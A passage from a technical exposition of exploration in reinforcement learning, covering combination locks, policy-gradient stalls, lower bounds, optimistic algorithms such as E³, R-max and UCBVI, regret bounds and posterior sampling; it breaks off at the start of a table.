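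An agent that generalises between states might seem able to avoid this, because it would not have to learn about each state separately. Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014), in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, show that generalisation alone does not help. Their task is a chain of N states with a reward of 1 at the right end. The agent starts at the left end and has N − 1 steps, exactly enough to reach the reward. Left moves always work. Right moves work with probability 1 − 1/N and otherwise take the agent left. Going right at every step reaches the reward with probability

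p* = (1 − 1/N)^(N−1),

which is about 0.37 for long chains. No other policy earns anything.

The agent uses *least-squares value iteration*. Like the Bellman calculation, this method works backwards from the last step, but it writes each Q-value as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the state and action. It fits the weights to the data, with a penalty on large weights. As long as every observed reward is zero, weights of zero fit perfectly, so all Q-values are zero and the two actions tie. Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration then both choose between the actions with equal probability.

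This is true for any set of features. Suppose the designer supplied the correct Q-values as the only feature. The agent would have only one weight to learn at each step, and it would solve the task by setting every weight to 1. But it would still set them all to 0 until it had seen a reward, which it would have to reach by chance. Good features help here only after the agent has found a reward.

In each episode the agent succeeds with probability p* × 2^−(N−1). It therefore fails 2^(N−1)/p* − 1 times on average before its first success, and each failure adds p* to the regret. Multiplying the two gives a regret of 2^(N−1) − p*, which is more than 2^(N−1) − 1. With twenty states, the first success takes about 1.4 million episodes and the regret is about 524,000. With fifty states, it takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ episodes.

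The argument depends on estimates that start at zero. If untried actions started with high estimates instead, the agent would no longer choose uniformly.

### Why policy gradients stall

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust a policy directly. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and the method repeatedly changes them in the direction that most increases the expected reward V. That direction is the gradient,

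∇V = Σ over s of d(s) × Σ over a of ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a),

where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and d(s) measures how often the current policy visits s. A state that the policy rarely visits has little influence on the update, even if a better action there would make a large difference.

In a lock with N states where a mistake ends the episode, suppose the policy picks the correct action with probability p in every state. Its value is pᴺ, and changing the probability in just one state changes the value at a rate of p^(N−1). With two actions, fifty states and p = 1/2, this rate is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. At p = 0.9 it is about 0.006, so the gradient becomes useful only when the policy is already close to the solution.

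A learning agent also has to estimate the gradient from its own episodes. Kakade and Langford point out that any sensible estimate is zero until the agent reaches the goal. Zero is a very accurate estimate of the gradient's size, since the true gradient is tiny, but it doesn't show which way to change the policy. The agent could instead use *importance sampling*, which means collecting data with a different policy and reweighting it to correct for the difference. Kakade and Langford conclude that this doesn't solve the problem, because the successful path would have a vastly different probability under a policy that reached the goal quickly than under the current policy. The correction would have to be exponentially large.

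The same difficulty can arise with only two states. In a second example from Kakade and Langford, an agent can stay in state i for a reward of 1 or stay in state j for a higher reward, and moving between them earns nothing. At first it spends 80% of its time in i. Because it visits i more often, it learns mainly to stay there, so it visits j even less and collects less of the data it needs to learn to stay in j. In their calculation, the share of time spent in j fell from 0.2 to as low as 10⁻⁷, and the average reward stayed near 1 for millions of time units.

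Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that exact gradients do not remove the problem. They study a chain of H + 2 states with four actions, one of which leads towards the reward. The discount factor is H/(H + 1), and the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. Suppose the correct action has a probability below 1/4 in every state, though no action has a probability of zero. Then the gradient is at most

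(1/3)^(H/4),

and the same limit applies to all higher derivatives up to an order of about H/(40 log 2H). The policy nevertheless falls short of the best one by at least (H + 1)/8, apart from a negligible correction. For H = 1,000, the gradient and the second derivatives are smaller than 10⁻¹¹⁹, while the policy loses at least 125 in total reward. An optimiser that uses second derivatives to escape flat regions would therefore have almost nothing to work with. The theorem's constants are loose, and it covers the gradient only from about H = 560 upwards, but the direct calculation for the lock shows the same decline in much shorter chains.

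Agarwal and colleagues stress that this limit applies to methods that search for a policy with a small gradient. Tabular algorithms that plan their exploration can learn the same chain from a polynomial number of samples. One gradient method, the *natural policy gradient*, also escapes the limit in theory. It rescales its updates to avoid neglecting rarely visited states. With exact gradients, it comes within α of the best policy after at most 2/((1 − γ)²α) updates, however many states there are. This guarantee does not help an agent in a lock, which would need to know the values of its actions but has seen only zero rewards.

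Changing where episodes start can also help. Agarwal and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient ascent needs at most polynomially many updates if the starting-state distribution gives enough probability to the states that the best policy visits. Their chain violates this *coverage* condition because every episode starts in the same state.

### What every algorithm must pay

The combination lock also gives a lower bound for every algorithm, and this one is polynomial. Suppose that in each state the correct action happens to be the last one the agent tries. Whatever its strategy, the agent must make A − 1 mistakes in each of the N states before it opens the lock. A careful agent, like the deep explorer in the deep sea, never repeats a mistake, and it succeeds after

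(A − 1)N + 1

attempts. For ten states and four actions, this is 31 attempts, while random choice needs about a million. Before trying an action, the agent cannot tell whether it is correct, so no method can guarantee fewer attempts.

A mistake in the hth state comes after h − 1 correct moves, so the total number of steps grows as AN²/2, which is on the order of SAH for S states, A actions and horizon H. Langford uses the lock in *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs* to prove this bound for any algorithm that matches the guarantee of E³. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced E³, a polynomial-time method, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. The same small task therefore gives an exponential bound for epsilon-greedy and a polynomial bound for all algorithms.

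Kakade extends the construction to tasks with many more states than steps by joining several locks end to end. For deterministic tasks, Kakade's upper and lower bounds are both of order SAH. An agent has at most SA untried actions and needs at most H steps to reach each one.

When results are partly random, a single try can't show whether an action is good, so the agent has to repeat it. This accounts for the higher rate of SAH³/α² episodes for general tabular tasks. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* attributes the three factors of H to three effects: longer episodes make total rewards more variable, this variability accumulates over the steps, and the estimates have to be reliable at every step.

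Discounted tasks follow the same pattern, with 1/(1 − γ) in the role of the horizon. *EUBRL* gives a lower bound on the order of

SA/(α²(1 − γ)³) × log(1/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds of the same form, apart from the contents of the logarithm, for a learner that receives independent samples of what follows each state and action. Such a learner does not have to explore at all. Having to travel to a state before trying an action there does not, therefore, change the main terms of the lower bound.

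For a task with a few thousand states, exponential learning times come from the exploration method and can be avoided. But Langford observes that if the number of states S is astronomically large, even the polynomial bound would make the problem unsolvable. Since people solve such problems every day, Langford concludes that the theory needs additional or different assumptions.

### When the number of states is exponential

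Suppose that every sequence of actions leads to its own state, so that the task is a tree with A branches at each step, and only one path ends in a reward. Nothing the agent learns on one path tells it anything about another. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, count the steps needed for an even chance of finding the best policy. They prove that for every algorithm some deterministic task takes at least

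H × (Aᴴ/2 − 1)

steps, with Aᴴ/2 rounded up, and that an algorithm which tries the sequences one by one never needs more than H × Aᴴ/2 with the same rounding.

With two actions and ten steps, there are 1,024 possible action sequences. A systematic search has an even chance of success after 512 episodes. An agent that acts at random needs 710 episodes for the same chance, because it sometimes repeats sequences. In an unstructured tree, random exploration thus needs less than 1.4 times as many episodes as the best possible method. The gap is far larger in a ten-state lock with two actions, where a careful agent needs at most 11 attempts.

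The tree has 1,023 states in which the agent must choose an action, and this number doubles with every extra step. A bound proportional to S is therefore also exponential in H, so the tree does not contradict the polynomial bounds.

Even a small number of hidden states can have the same effect. An agent learns from a failed attempt at a lock because it can see where it went wrong. If it saw only whether the whole attempt had succeeded, it would have to test complete action sequences, as in the tree. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) prove in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* that with 2H hidden states, any algorithm may need on the order of Aᴴ/α² episodes.

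The bound holds even if the learner only has to find the best policy in a given class of policies that react to the current observation. It also holds if the learner instead has a list of candidate value functions that includes the correct one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues obtain a polynomial guarantee by assuming that the correct value function is on the list and depends only on the current observation and action, and that actions have deterministic effects. The number of episodes then depends on the number of hidden states, even if there are infinitely many possible observations.

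A robot with a camera, for example, may have only a few places it can be in, but no two of its images are exactly alike. An agent that treats every image as a separate state will almost never see the same state twice, so it cannot build up a record of which actions it has tried in each state.

One possible remedy is to start some episodes partway through the task, as Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002. In an ordinary lock, the agent starts in the last state and finds the correct action within A tries. It then starts one state earlier and repeats the process, learning the whole lock in at most AN short episodes.

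Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such resets can fail in tasks with rich observations when the learner looks for the best policy in a given class, which might not include the best policy overall. They left open whether resets would be enough if the class did include it. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, settled this question with results obtained using GPT 5.6 Pro. Even when the class includes the best policy overall, deterministic algorithms that return a policy from the class can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H. This holds even if no policy reaches any state with more than four times the probability that the reset distribution gives it.

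Li's task has two actions and one correct sequence of them. At each step the agent is in one of four hidden states (good, bad, verifier or neutral) and sees only a fresh observation that does not reveal the state. A normal episode starts in the good state. In the first half, a mistake moves the agent from good to bad or from verifier to neutral. In the second half, a mistake moves it from verifier to bad, and actions have no effect in the other three states. The only reward comes at the end, and the table shows it for an episode that starts from a reset in the first half.

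| Hidden state at the reset | No mistakes | Mistake in the first half | Mistake only in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The reset picks each of the four states with equal probability. After a mistake anywhere in its sequence, the agent gets 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so it gets no hint that part of the sequence was right. Only a completely correct sequence changes these odds, and it includes nearly half the task's actions even when the reset comes as late as possible within the first half.

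The agent also cannot learn the sequence by working backwards from the end, because resets in the second half place it only in good or bad states, where its actions no longer matter. A normal episode earns a reward only if the first H/2 actions are all correct. For H = 100, an agent acting at random does this about once in 10¹⁵ episodes.

Random exploration needs fewer attempts when the reset distribution covers the states well. Suppose that after any single action in any state, no next state is more than C times as likely as under the reset distribution. Li proves that, for a fixed C and a fixed number of actions, the number of attempts then grows exponentially only with √H. The method divides the H-step episode into √H blocks of √H steps and learns the last block first. To learn a block, it acts uniformly at random within that block, then follows what it has already learned for the later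 ones. With H = 100 and two actions, each block has ten steps, and a random guess matches a given ten-action sequence once in 1,024 tries on average. Random exploration is therefore feasible over short stretches, although errors can still multiply from one block to the next.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that a second kind of reset can make learning tractable under the same coverage condition, if there are few hidden states and each observation belongs to only one of them. The learner can still start from the reset distribution, but it can also return to any exact observation it has already seen. It can then try different actions from there and compare the results, which it could not do when every observation was new.

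## Optimism as a way to plan for information

In a tabular task, an agent can record what it has tried in each state and plan a route to the states where it has little data. The standard Bellman calculation already finds rewards many steps away, so if the agent assigns a high value wherever it has little data, the same calculation leads it there. This approach is called *optimism* because the agent acts as if whatever is still uncertain were as good as the data allow. The agent then either collects the reward it expected or learns that its estimate was too high.

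### Known states and the way out of them

Kearns and Singh's algorithm E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit) treats unknown states as goals to reach, though it does not yet use optimistic values. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate its rewards and transition probabilities accurately. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there.

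When the agent arrives in a known state, it builds a model of the known part of the task. The model contains all the known states and one extra state that stands for everything else. Any move out of the known part leads to this extra state and stays there. The agent then makes two plans, each H steps long:

- The exploitation plan collects as much reward as possible, and the extra state pays nothing.
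- The exploration plan makes the chance of reaching the extra state as high as possible, and only the extra state pays.

If the exploitation plan earns close to the best possible return, the agent follows it. Otherwise it follows the exploration plan.

One of the two plans always works. Suppose the best policy for the whole task earns at least α more than any policy can earn inside the known part. The difference must come from runs that leave the known part, so if no run can earn more than G, the best policy must leave with probability at least α/G. The agent doesn't know this policy, but its exploration plan has the highest possible chance of leaving, so that chance is also at least α/G. With G = 10 and α = 1, an agent that could earn at least 1 more by leaving the known part has at least a 10% chance of reaching an unknown state within H steps.

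Each escape adds at least one visit to an unknown state, and a state becomes known after m visits. With S states, the agent can therefore make at most Sm such visits before it knows every state. It may be able to stop exploring much earlier, because it doesn't need to know states the best policy never visits.

In a ten-state combination lock with four actions, the agent needs to try each action only once in each state to learn what it does, because the lock is deterministic. Suppose the agent knows the first six states. Its exploitation plan yields no reward. By following its exploration plan, it takes the six correct actions to reach state seven and tries something new there. An agent acting at random would reach state seven in one attempt out of 4,096 on average.

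The proof requires m to be of the order of (SHG/α)⁴. Leaving out logarithms and the variance of the rewards, the total number of steps in a discounted task is then of the order of (SHG/α)⁵. If the reward per step is at most 1, G is at most H, so the total is at most of the order of S⁵H¹⁰/α⁵. This bound is polynomial, but when S = H and α = 1, it exceeds 2ᴴ for every H from 2 to 99. Kearns and Singh made no serious attempt to reduce it and wrote that the bounds were far too large to claim practical relevance.

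In this form, E³ needs the value of the best possible return to choose between its plans. Kearns and Singh remove this requirement by having the agent explore whenever its chance of escape is high enough, but the agent then explores everything within reach before it exploits anything. They also suggest following the exploration plan only with a small probability that shrinks over time. This resembles epsilon-greedy, except that the random event starts a multi-step plan instead of a single action.

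### One plan instead of two

Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz merged the two plans in an algorithm called R-max. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, write it as a single set of Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ over s′ of P̂(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), if the agent has tried a in s at least m times,

Q(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ), otherwise.

Here r̂ and P̂ are the observed average reward and transition frequencies. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so an untried action gets the highest possible value estimate. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

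Suppose an agent already earns r per step and could instead walk d steps without reward to reach an untried action. Staying is worth r/(1 − γ) and walking appears to be worth γᵈ/(1 − γ), so the agent walks if γᵈ is greater than r, without having to decide explicitly whether to explore. With γ = 0.99 and an untried action ten steps away, it walks unless it already earns more than 0.90 per step. At a hundred steps, the threshold is 0.37.

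Strehl and colleagues prove a general result for agents that always take the action with the highest estimate. It requires the estimates to be optimistic, to be accurate for the part of the task the agent knows, and to change only a limited number of times. At every step, the agent is then in one of two situations. If it is unlikely to meet anything unknown soon, its estimates describe what will actually happen, and because they are optimistic, its policy must be nearly the best. If it is likely to meet something unknown, it will probably learn from it, which can happen only a limited number of times. For R-max, the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than α worse than the best is at most of the order of

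S²A/(α³(1 − γ)⁶),

leaving out logarithms.

The designer can also replace 1/(1 − γ) with any tighter upper bound on the true value. R-max then needs to learn only about actions whose upper bound is not clearly below the best action's value. In the deep sea, a designer who knows that a left move puts the chest out of reach could give the cells below the diagonal a value of 0, so the agent would have no reason to explore them.

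### Bonuses that travel backwards

R-max treats an action as completely unknown until the m-th try and as known from then on. A more gradual method gives each action an *exploration bonus* that shrinks as the agent tries it more often. The average of n independent outcomes typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the bonus has the form c/√n and halves when the number of tries quadruples.

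In an algorithm called UCBVI, the agent adds the bonus to the reward inside the Bellman calculation. As Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Closing the Log Gap*, the agent computes the following before each episode, starting from the last step:

Qₕ(s, a) = min{ r(s, a) + Σ over s′ of P̂(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) + b(s, a), H − h + 1 },

where Vₕ₊₁(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state, b is the bonus and H − h + 1 is the most that the remaining steps can pay. Because V already contains the bonuses of later steps, a poorly known action raises the value of every action that leads to it.

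A chain of five states shows the effect. The agent starts in state 1 and in each state either goes right or stops, which ends the episode. Stopping pays 0.2 in state 1 and nothing elsewhere. Going right pays nothing until state 5, where it may earn a prize of 1 and also ends the episode. The agent gives untried actions a value of 1, uses a bonus of 0.5/√n and caps all values at 1. If two actions tie, it stops, which makes the prize harder to find.

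In the first episode, all actions have the same value and the agent stops. Stopping in state 1 is now worth 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and going right is still worth 1. In the second episode, the agent goes right and stops in state 2. It still hasn't tried going right in state 2, so that action is still worth 1, which keeps the value of going right in state 1 at 1. The agent gets one state farther in each of the next three episodes, and in the sixth it reaches the place where the prize could be. If the prize is there, the agent goes right from then on. This takes N + 1 episodes, as many as the careful explorer in the deep sea needs at worst.

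If there is no prize, the values of going right begin to fall from the far end:

| After episode | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

After eight episodes, for example, the agent has gone right twice in state 5, so going right there is worth 0.5/√2 = 0.35. It has gone right four times in state 4, so going right there is worth a bonus of 0.25 plus the 0.35 from state 5, or 0.60. After ten episodes, the bonus for going right in state 1 is only 0.17, while stopping there is still worth 0.7. The agent keeps going right because of the bonuses in later states.

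Now suppose the agent uses the same bonus but doesn't pass it back. It scores each action by its average reward plus that action's own bonus, which is one-step information seeking again. In state 1, it goes right in episodes 2, 5, 14, 36, 106 and 455, once more around episode 14,700, and never again, because 0.5/√7 is less than 0.2. In the later states, it alternates between stopping and going right. Of its seven visits to state 2, three continue to state 3, one of those continues to state 4, and none reaches state 5, so the agent never finds out about the prize.

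If stopping in state 1 gave no reward, the agent would alternate there too. It would then move on from each state on half of its visits there, and would first try for the prize in episode 32. With twenty states, this would take about a million episodes, as it does for an agent acting at random. In 1999, Nicolas Meuleau and Paul Bourgine described this as the difference between measuring uncertainty locally and propagating it back from state to state.

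### Why optimism limits regret

Optimism also makes it possible to bound the agent's losses without knowing the best policy. The first step is to show that the value estimates are optimistic everywhere, working backwards from the end of the episode. After the last step, the estimated and true values are both zero. Suppose the estimates are high enough at step h + 1. Then the estimate for the best action at step h can be too low only if the observed frequencies P̂ make the future look worse than it is. The designer makes the bonus large enough to cover this error with high probability, so the estimates at step h are high enough too.

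Let V* be the value of the best policy from the starting state, V(π) the value of the agent's policy π, and V̂ the agent's optimistic estimate of that value. Since V̂ is at least V*, the regret in one episode, V* − V(π), is at most V̂ − V(π). This bound is the amount by which the agent overestimated the value of its own policy, and it doesn't involve the best policy.

The difference splits into one piece per step. The *Bellman error* of an entry is

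δₕ(s, a) = Q̂ₕ(s, a) − r(s, a) − E[ V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) ],

the amount by which the agent's estimate exceeds the true reward plus its own estimate for the next state. At the first step, the agent's total overestimate equals δ₁ plus its expected overestimate at the second step, and so on until the end of the episode. Therefore

V* − V(π) ≤ E[ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_H ],

where the average is over the states and actions along the agent's own path. In the second episode of the five-state chain, the agent expected 1 and got nothing. The error for going right in state 1 was zero, and the error for stopping in state 2 was 1. The entry responsible for the loss was therefore one the agent had just visited and could correct.

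Each error is at most about twice the bonus, so the regret is at most a constant times the sum of the bonuses the agent meets. An entry with n visits contributes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n. There are SAH entries and KH visits in all, and the sum is largest when every entry gets K/(SA) of them:

SAH × 2√(K/(SA)) = 2H√(SAK).

A simple bonus is about H/√n, because values range from 0 to H. This gives regret of order √(SAH⁴K). A bonus based on the variance of the next state's value, instead of its range, reduces regret by a factor of √H, to the best possible rate of √(SAH³K).

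### What the main algorithms guarantee

Thomas Jaksch and colleagues proved an early regret bound of this kind for UCRL2, in tasks that run without restarts. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes their work as foundational. UCRL2 keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities for every state and action and plans in the most favourable MDP within these ranges. Its regret after T steps is on the order of DS√(AT), where the *diameter* D is the average number of steps the best policy takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) points out that H plays roughly the same role as D in tasks with episodes.

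UCRL2, UCBVI and R-max all store a model of the task, unlike Q-learning. Strehl and colleagues also analyse a version of Q-learning called delayed Q-learning. All values start at their upper limit. The agent waits until it has tried an action m times, averages what it saw, adds a small constant, and replaces the old value only if the new one is clearly lower. Values can therefore only fall, and each can fall only a limited number of times. The number of steps with a poor policy is at most of the order of SA/(α⁴(1 − γ)⁸), again ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound has one factor of S less than the bound for R-max because the agent estimates SA values rather than S²A transition probabilities, but it depends more strongly on α and γ. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, it is smaller than the R-max bound only above 100,000 states.

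Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, stay closer to ordinary Q-learning and update after every step. They start every value at H, add a bonus of order √(H³/t) at the t-th visit to an entry, and use the step size

η = (H + 1)/(H + t).

With H = 10, the hundredth visit has a step size of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for a plain average. The larger step size lets the agent forget early updates, which relied on poor estimates of the next state's value. These changes are enough to reduce the learning time from exponential, as in epsilon-greedy Q-learning, to polynomial.

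The table gives the leading term of the regret after K episodes, without constants and logarithms, using conversions from Jin and colleagues. The last column shows this term divided by K for S = H = 10, A = 2 and K = 1 billion, where an episode's total reward is at most 10.

| Method | Regret | Loss per episode |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | at least √(H⁵S²AK) | 0.14 |
| Q-learning, simple bonus | √(H⁵SAK) | 0.045 |
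| Q-learning, variance-based bonus | √(H⁴SAK) | 0.014 |
| UCBVI | √(H³SAK) | 0.0045 |

Delayed Q-learning's regret grows as the ⅘ power of the number of steps, while the regret of the others grows as the square root. Q-learning with bonuses has somewhat higher regret than UCBVI but needs far less memory, because with a thousand states its table has a thousandth as many entries as a full model.

The leading term describes an algorithm's performance only after a *burn-in* period. According to Zhang and colleagues, UCBVI reaches the best rate only after about S³AH³ episodes, or two million in the example. One variant of Q-learning needs S⁶A⁴H²⁷ episodes, which is more than 10³⁴. Zhang and colleagues removed the burn-in by modifying an optimistic algorithm called MVP. The modified version achieves the best rate, up to logarithmic factors, for every number of episodes K.

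Zamir and colleagues then removed the logarithms from the leading term by giving up strict optimism, and their bound matches the lower bound up to a constant once K is large. Ordinary bonuses contain a factor like log K so that no estimate is ever too low, but this factor adds regret at every visit. In the new algorithm, the logarithm shrinks as visits accumulate. Some estimates may then be too low, but the added regret is provably no larger than √(H³SAK). *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) proves a bound that also matches the lower bound, up to logarithms, for tasks in which an adversary can change the losses from one episode to the next.

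### Exploring before the reward is known

The exploration plan in E³ ignores the task's rewards and rewards the agent only for reaching unknown states. *Reward-free exploration* extends this to the whole learning period, during which the agent sees no task rewards. It is then given a reward function and must produce a policy whose value is within α of the best, without collecting more data.

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that reward-free exploration takes at least on the order of S²AH³/α² episodes when transition probabilities can differ from step to step. Earlier algorithms achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors. The rate is S times the number of episodes needed to learn for a single known reward. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains, the reward revealed later might depend entirely on one state, so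 the agent cannot neglect any state it can reach. Reward-free exploration saves episodes overall once the agent faces more than about S different tasks in the same environment.

Agents can explore in far fewer episodes when they know the possible rewards in advance. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives the agent a list of M reward functions and asks for a good policy for each. Its algorithm needs about SAH³ log M/α² episodes, up to further logarithms and without a burn-in. With a hundred rewards and a hundred states, learning all the tasks together takes about five times as many episodes as learning one, compared with about a hundred times as many for learning each task separately or for reward-free exploration. Before each episode, the algorithm picks a reward at random, favouring those with the largest gap between an optimistic and a cautious estimate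 of the agent's performance, and acts optimistically for it.

Ridel and Cohen's algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty during exploration but subtracts a penalty for it when computing the final policy. The agent can no longer learn from mistakes at that point, so uncertainty about an action only adds risk.

### Separate bonuses and hard planning problems

Osband and colleagues object that bonuses set without regard to the connections between states can waste a lot of data. Suppose the rewards in the five-state chain are noisy, there is no prize, and the agent has gone all the way to the right n times. Five bonuses of 0.5/√n add up to 2.5/√n, which stays above the 0.2 for stopping until the 157th trip. But this sum assumes that all five estimates are too low at once. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their typical total is √5 × 0.5/√n, or about 1.1/√n, which falls below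 0.2 after 32 trips. The agent therefore makes about five times as many trips as its joint uncertainty justifies, and in a chain of N states the factor is N.

Coupling the uncertainties would not improve the worst-case rate, since UCBVI already reaches the lower bound for tabular tasks. The objection applies to the many tasks that are easier than the worst case. Posterior sampling, the main alternative to optimism, avoids adding up separate bonuses by drawing one guess about the whole task.

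Optimism that accounts for these connections is often impossible to compute, as Osband and colleagues also note. With a table, the agent can raise each entry separately and then run the Bellman calculation. If the agent generalises between states, changing one value changes others, so it has to search all the value functions or models that fit its data for the one that predicts the highest return. No efficient method for this search is known in general.

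The difficulty appears even when the task has a compact description. Thirty yes-or-no variables describe about a billion states, but if each variable depends on only a few others, an agent can learn how they change from relatively little data. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an annotated list of results, notes that Kearns and Daphne Koller extended efficient exploration to such tasks in 1999, but only for an agent that can solve a very hard planning problem. Agents with neural networks instead use approximate bonuses, which lack these guarantees.

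### When there is no way back

An optimistic agent tries every action it cannot rule out, including some it cannot undo. Suppose an agent can work for a reward of 0.9 per step and has never tried its only other action, which leads to a trap, a state with no exit and no reward. With γ = 0.99, working is worth 90, but R-max gives the untried action a value of 100, so the agent takes it and earns no reward from then on.

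If the task restarts every ten steps, the agent loses at most 9 in that episode and can work again in the next. Claude-Nicolas Fiechter's polynomial guarantee from 1994 depended on a reset that returned the agent to the start. Later algorithms don't need the reset, but their guarantees are weaker than they seem. In discounted tasks, Kearns and Singh guarantee a near-optimal policy from the state where the agent ends up, but in the trap every policy is optimal. The measure that Strehl and colleagues use also evaluates the agent from its current state, so it counts one mistake for stepping into the trap and none afterwards, although the agent loses 0.9 at every step.

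Other guarantees exclude traps or lower the standard of comparison. The bound for UCRL2 depends on the diameter, which is infinite if the agent cannot leave some state, so the bound then gives no guarantee. For undiscounted tasks with traps, Kearns and Singh suggest comparing the agent with what a policy earns from its worst starting state. In this example, the worst starting state is the trap, where the return is zero.

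No other way of exploring can remove the problem, because the agent cannot tell in advance where the untried action leads. In a second possible world, the action pays 1 at every step from then on. An agent that never tries it loses 0.1 per step in that world, and an agent that does try it loses 0.9 per step in the world with the trap. If the trap has probability p, trying the action is worth 100(1 − p) on average, so a Bayes-optimal agent tries it only if p is below 0.1, whereas R-max tries it whatever p is.

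## Acting on one random belief for a whole episode

An optimistic agent acts on the best case consistent with its data, whereas an agent that uses *posterior sampling* picks a case at random, with more likely cases having a higher chance. It acts as if that case were true for a whole episode, then picks again.

The idea, also known as Thompson sampling, goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. Strens (2000) applied it to MDPs as a heuristic. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) proved the first regret bound for it and gave it its present name, *posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (PSRL).

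### One plausible model per episode

The agent starts with a prior over MDPs. The *posterior* is this prior updated with the data so far. Before each episode, the agent draws one MDP from the posterior and uses the Bellman equation to compute the best policy for that MDP. It follows this policy until the episode ends, then updates the posterior with the new data.

Suppose the robot has tried to move right from the corridor ten times and its wheels slipped twice. A common prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary slip to these counts. The robot's belief about the probability of success then has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so one draw might be 0.65 and the next 0.85. After a thousand tries with 200 slips, the mean is about 0.80 and the standard deviation only about 0.013, so the robot is in effect planning with the true value. When a move can lead to more than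 two states, the agent can use a *Dirichlet distribution*, which also starts from imaginary counts and adds the real ones.

PSRL chooses each policy with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the data. The agent therefore rarely tries something that is almost certainly bad, whereas epsilon-greedy keeps trying every action at a fixed rate.

PSRL is not Bayes-optimal, because it doesn't account for how many episodes remain or how bad a wrong guess would be. The agent in the earlier example can work for 0.9 per step or try an unknown action that might lead to a trap. If the trap has probability 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent never tries the action. A sampling agent tries it on one draw in a hundred. It learns nothing new while it works, so it will probably be in the trap within a hundred draws.

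### Why the draw has to last

Suppose an agent in the deep sea knows the labels along the diagonal but has not opened the chest. If it draws a belief about the chest once per episode, it draws treasure half the time and then goes right at every step, so it takes two episodes on average to open the chest. If it draws again from the same beliefs at every step, it has to draw treasure N times in a row to reach the chest, because a single draw of a bomb sends it left. The chance of that is 2⁻ᴺ per episode, or one in 1,024 for a 10 × 10 grid, which is no better than choosing every action at random.

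*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) treats an episode as one round of a bandit in which every arm is a complete policy. It warns that drawing a new policy at every step can be extremely inefficient.

*Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) proposed an early method of this kind. The method keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value, but Osband and colleagues point out that it draws new values from these distributions at every step and so does not explore deeply. Redrawing makes the agent change direction even when it has learned nothing new. An agent can choose one action at a time and still explore deeply, as value-IDS does, if its rule keeps favouring the moves that lead to the unknown reward.

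Some tasks have no episodes, so the designer must choose how long the agent keeps each draw. If the agent drops a draw too early, it never finishes a plan, and if it keeps one too long, it follows a guess its data have already contradicted. Strens suggested a period related to the number of steps the agent needs to plan ahead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) follows this suggestion and contrasts it with Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun's 2010 proposal to redraw at every step. In their experiments without resets, Osband and colleagues borrowed a rule from UCRL2, under which the agent redraws once it has doubled the number of times it has tried any one action in any one state. *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (2017) adds a limit on how fast the periods between draws can grow.

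### Why a random guess limits regret

The regret proof for optimism relied on estimates that are never too low. A random draw can be too low, but it is not too low on average. Given the data, the true MDP M and the drawn MDP Mₖ have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable value has the same average in both. In the formula for expected regret, one can therefore replace the unknown best value V\*(M) with the value the agent computed for its draw:

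E[ V\*(M) − V(πₖ, M) ] = E[ V\*(Mₖ) − V(πₖ, M) ],

where V(πₖ, M) is what the agent's policy πₖ earns in the true task. The right-hand side is the amount by which the agent overestimated its own policy. As with optimism, it splits into Bellman errors along the agent's own path, and these shrink as the agent collects data there.

The deep sea with known labels shows that the two sides agree only on average. The four combinations of draw and truth are equally likely:

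| Draw | Truth | Regret | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
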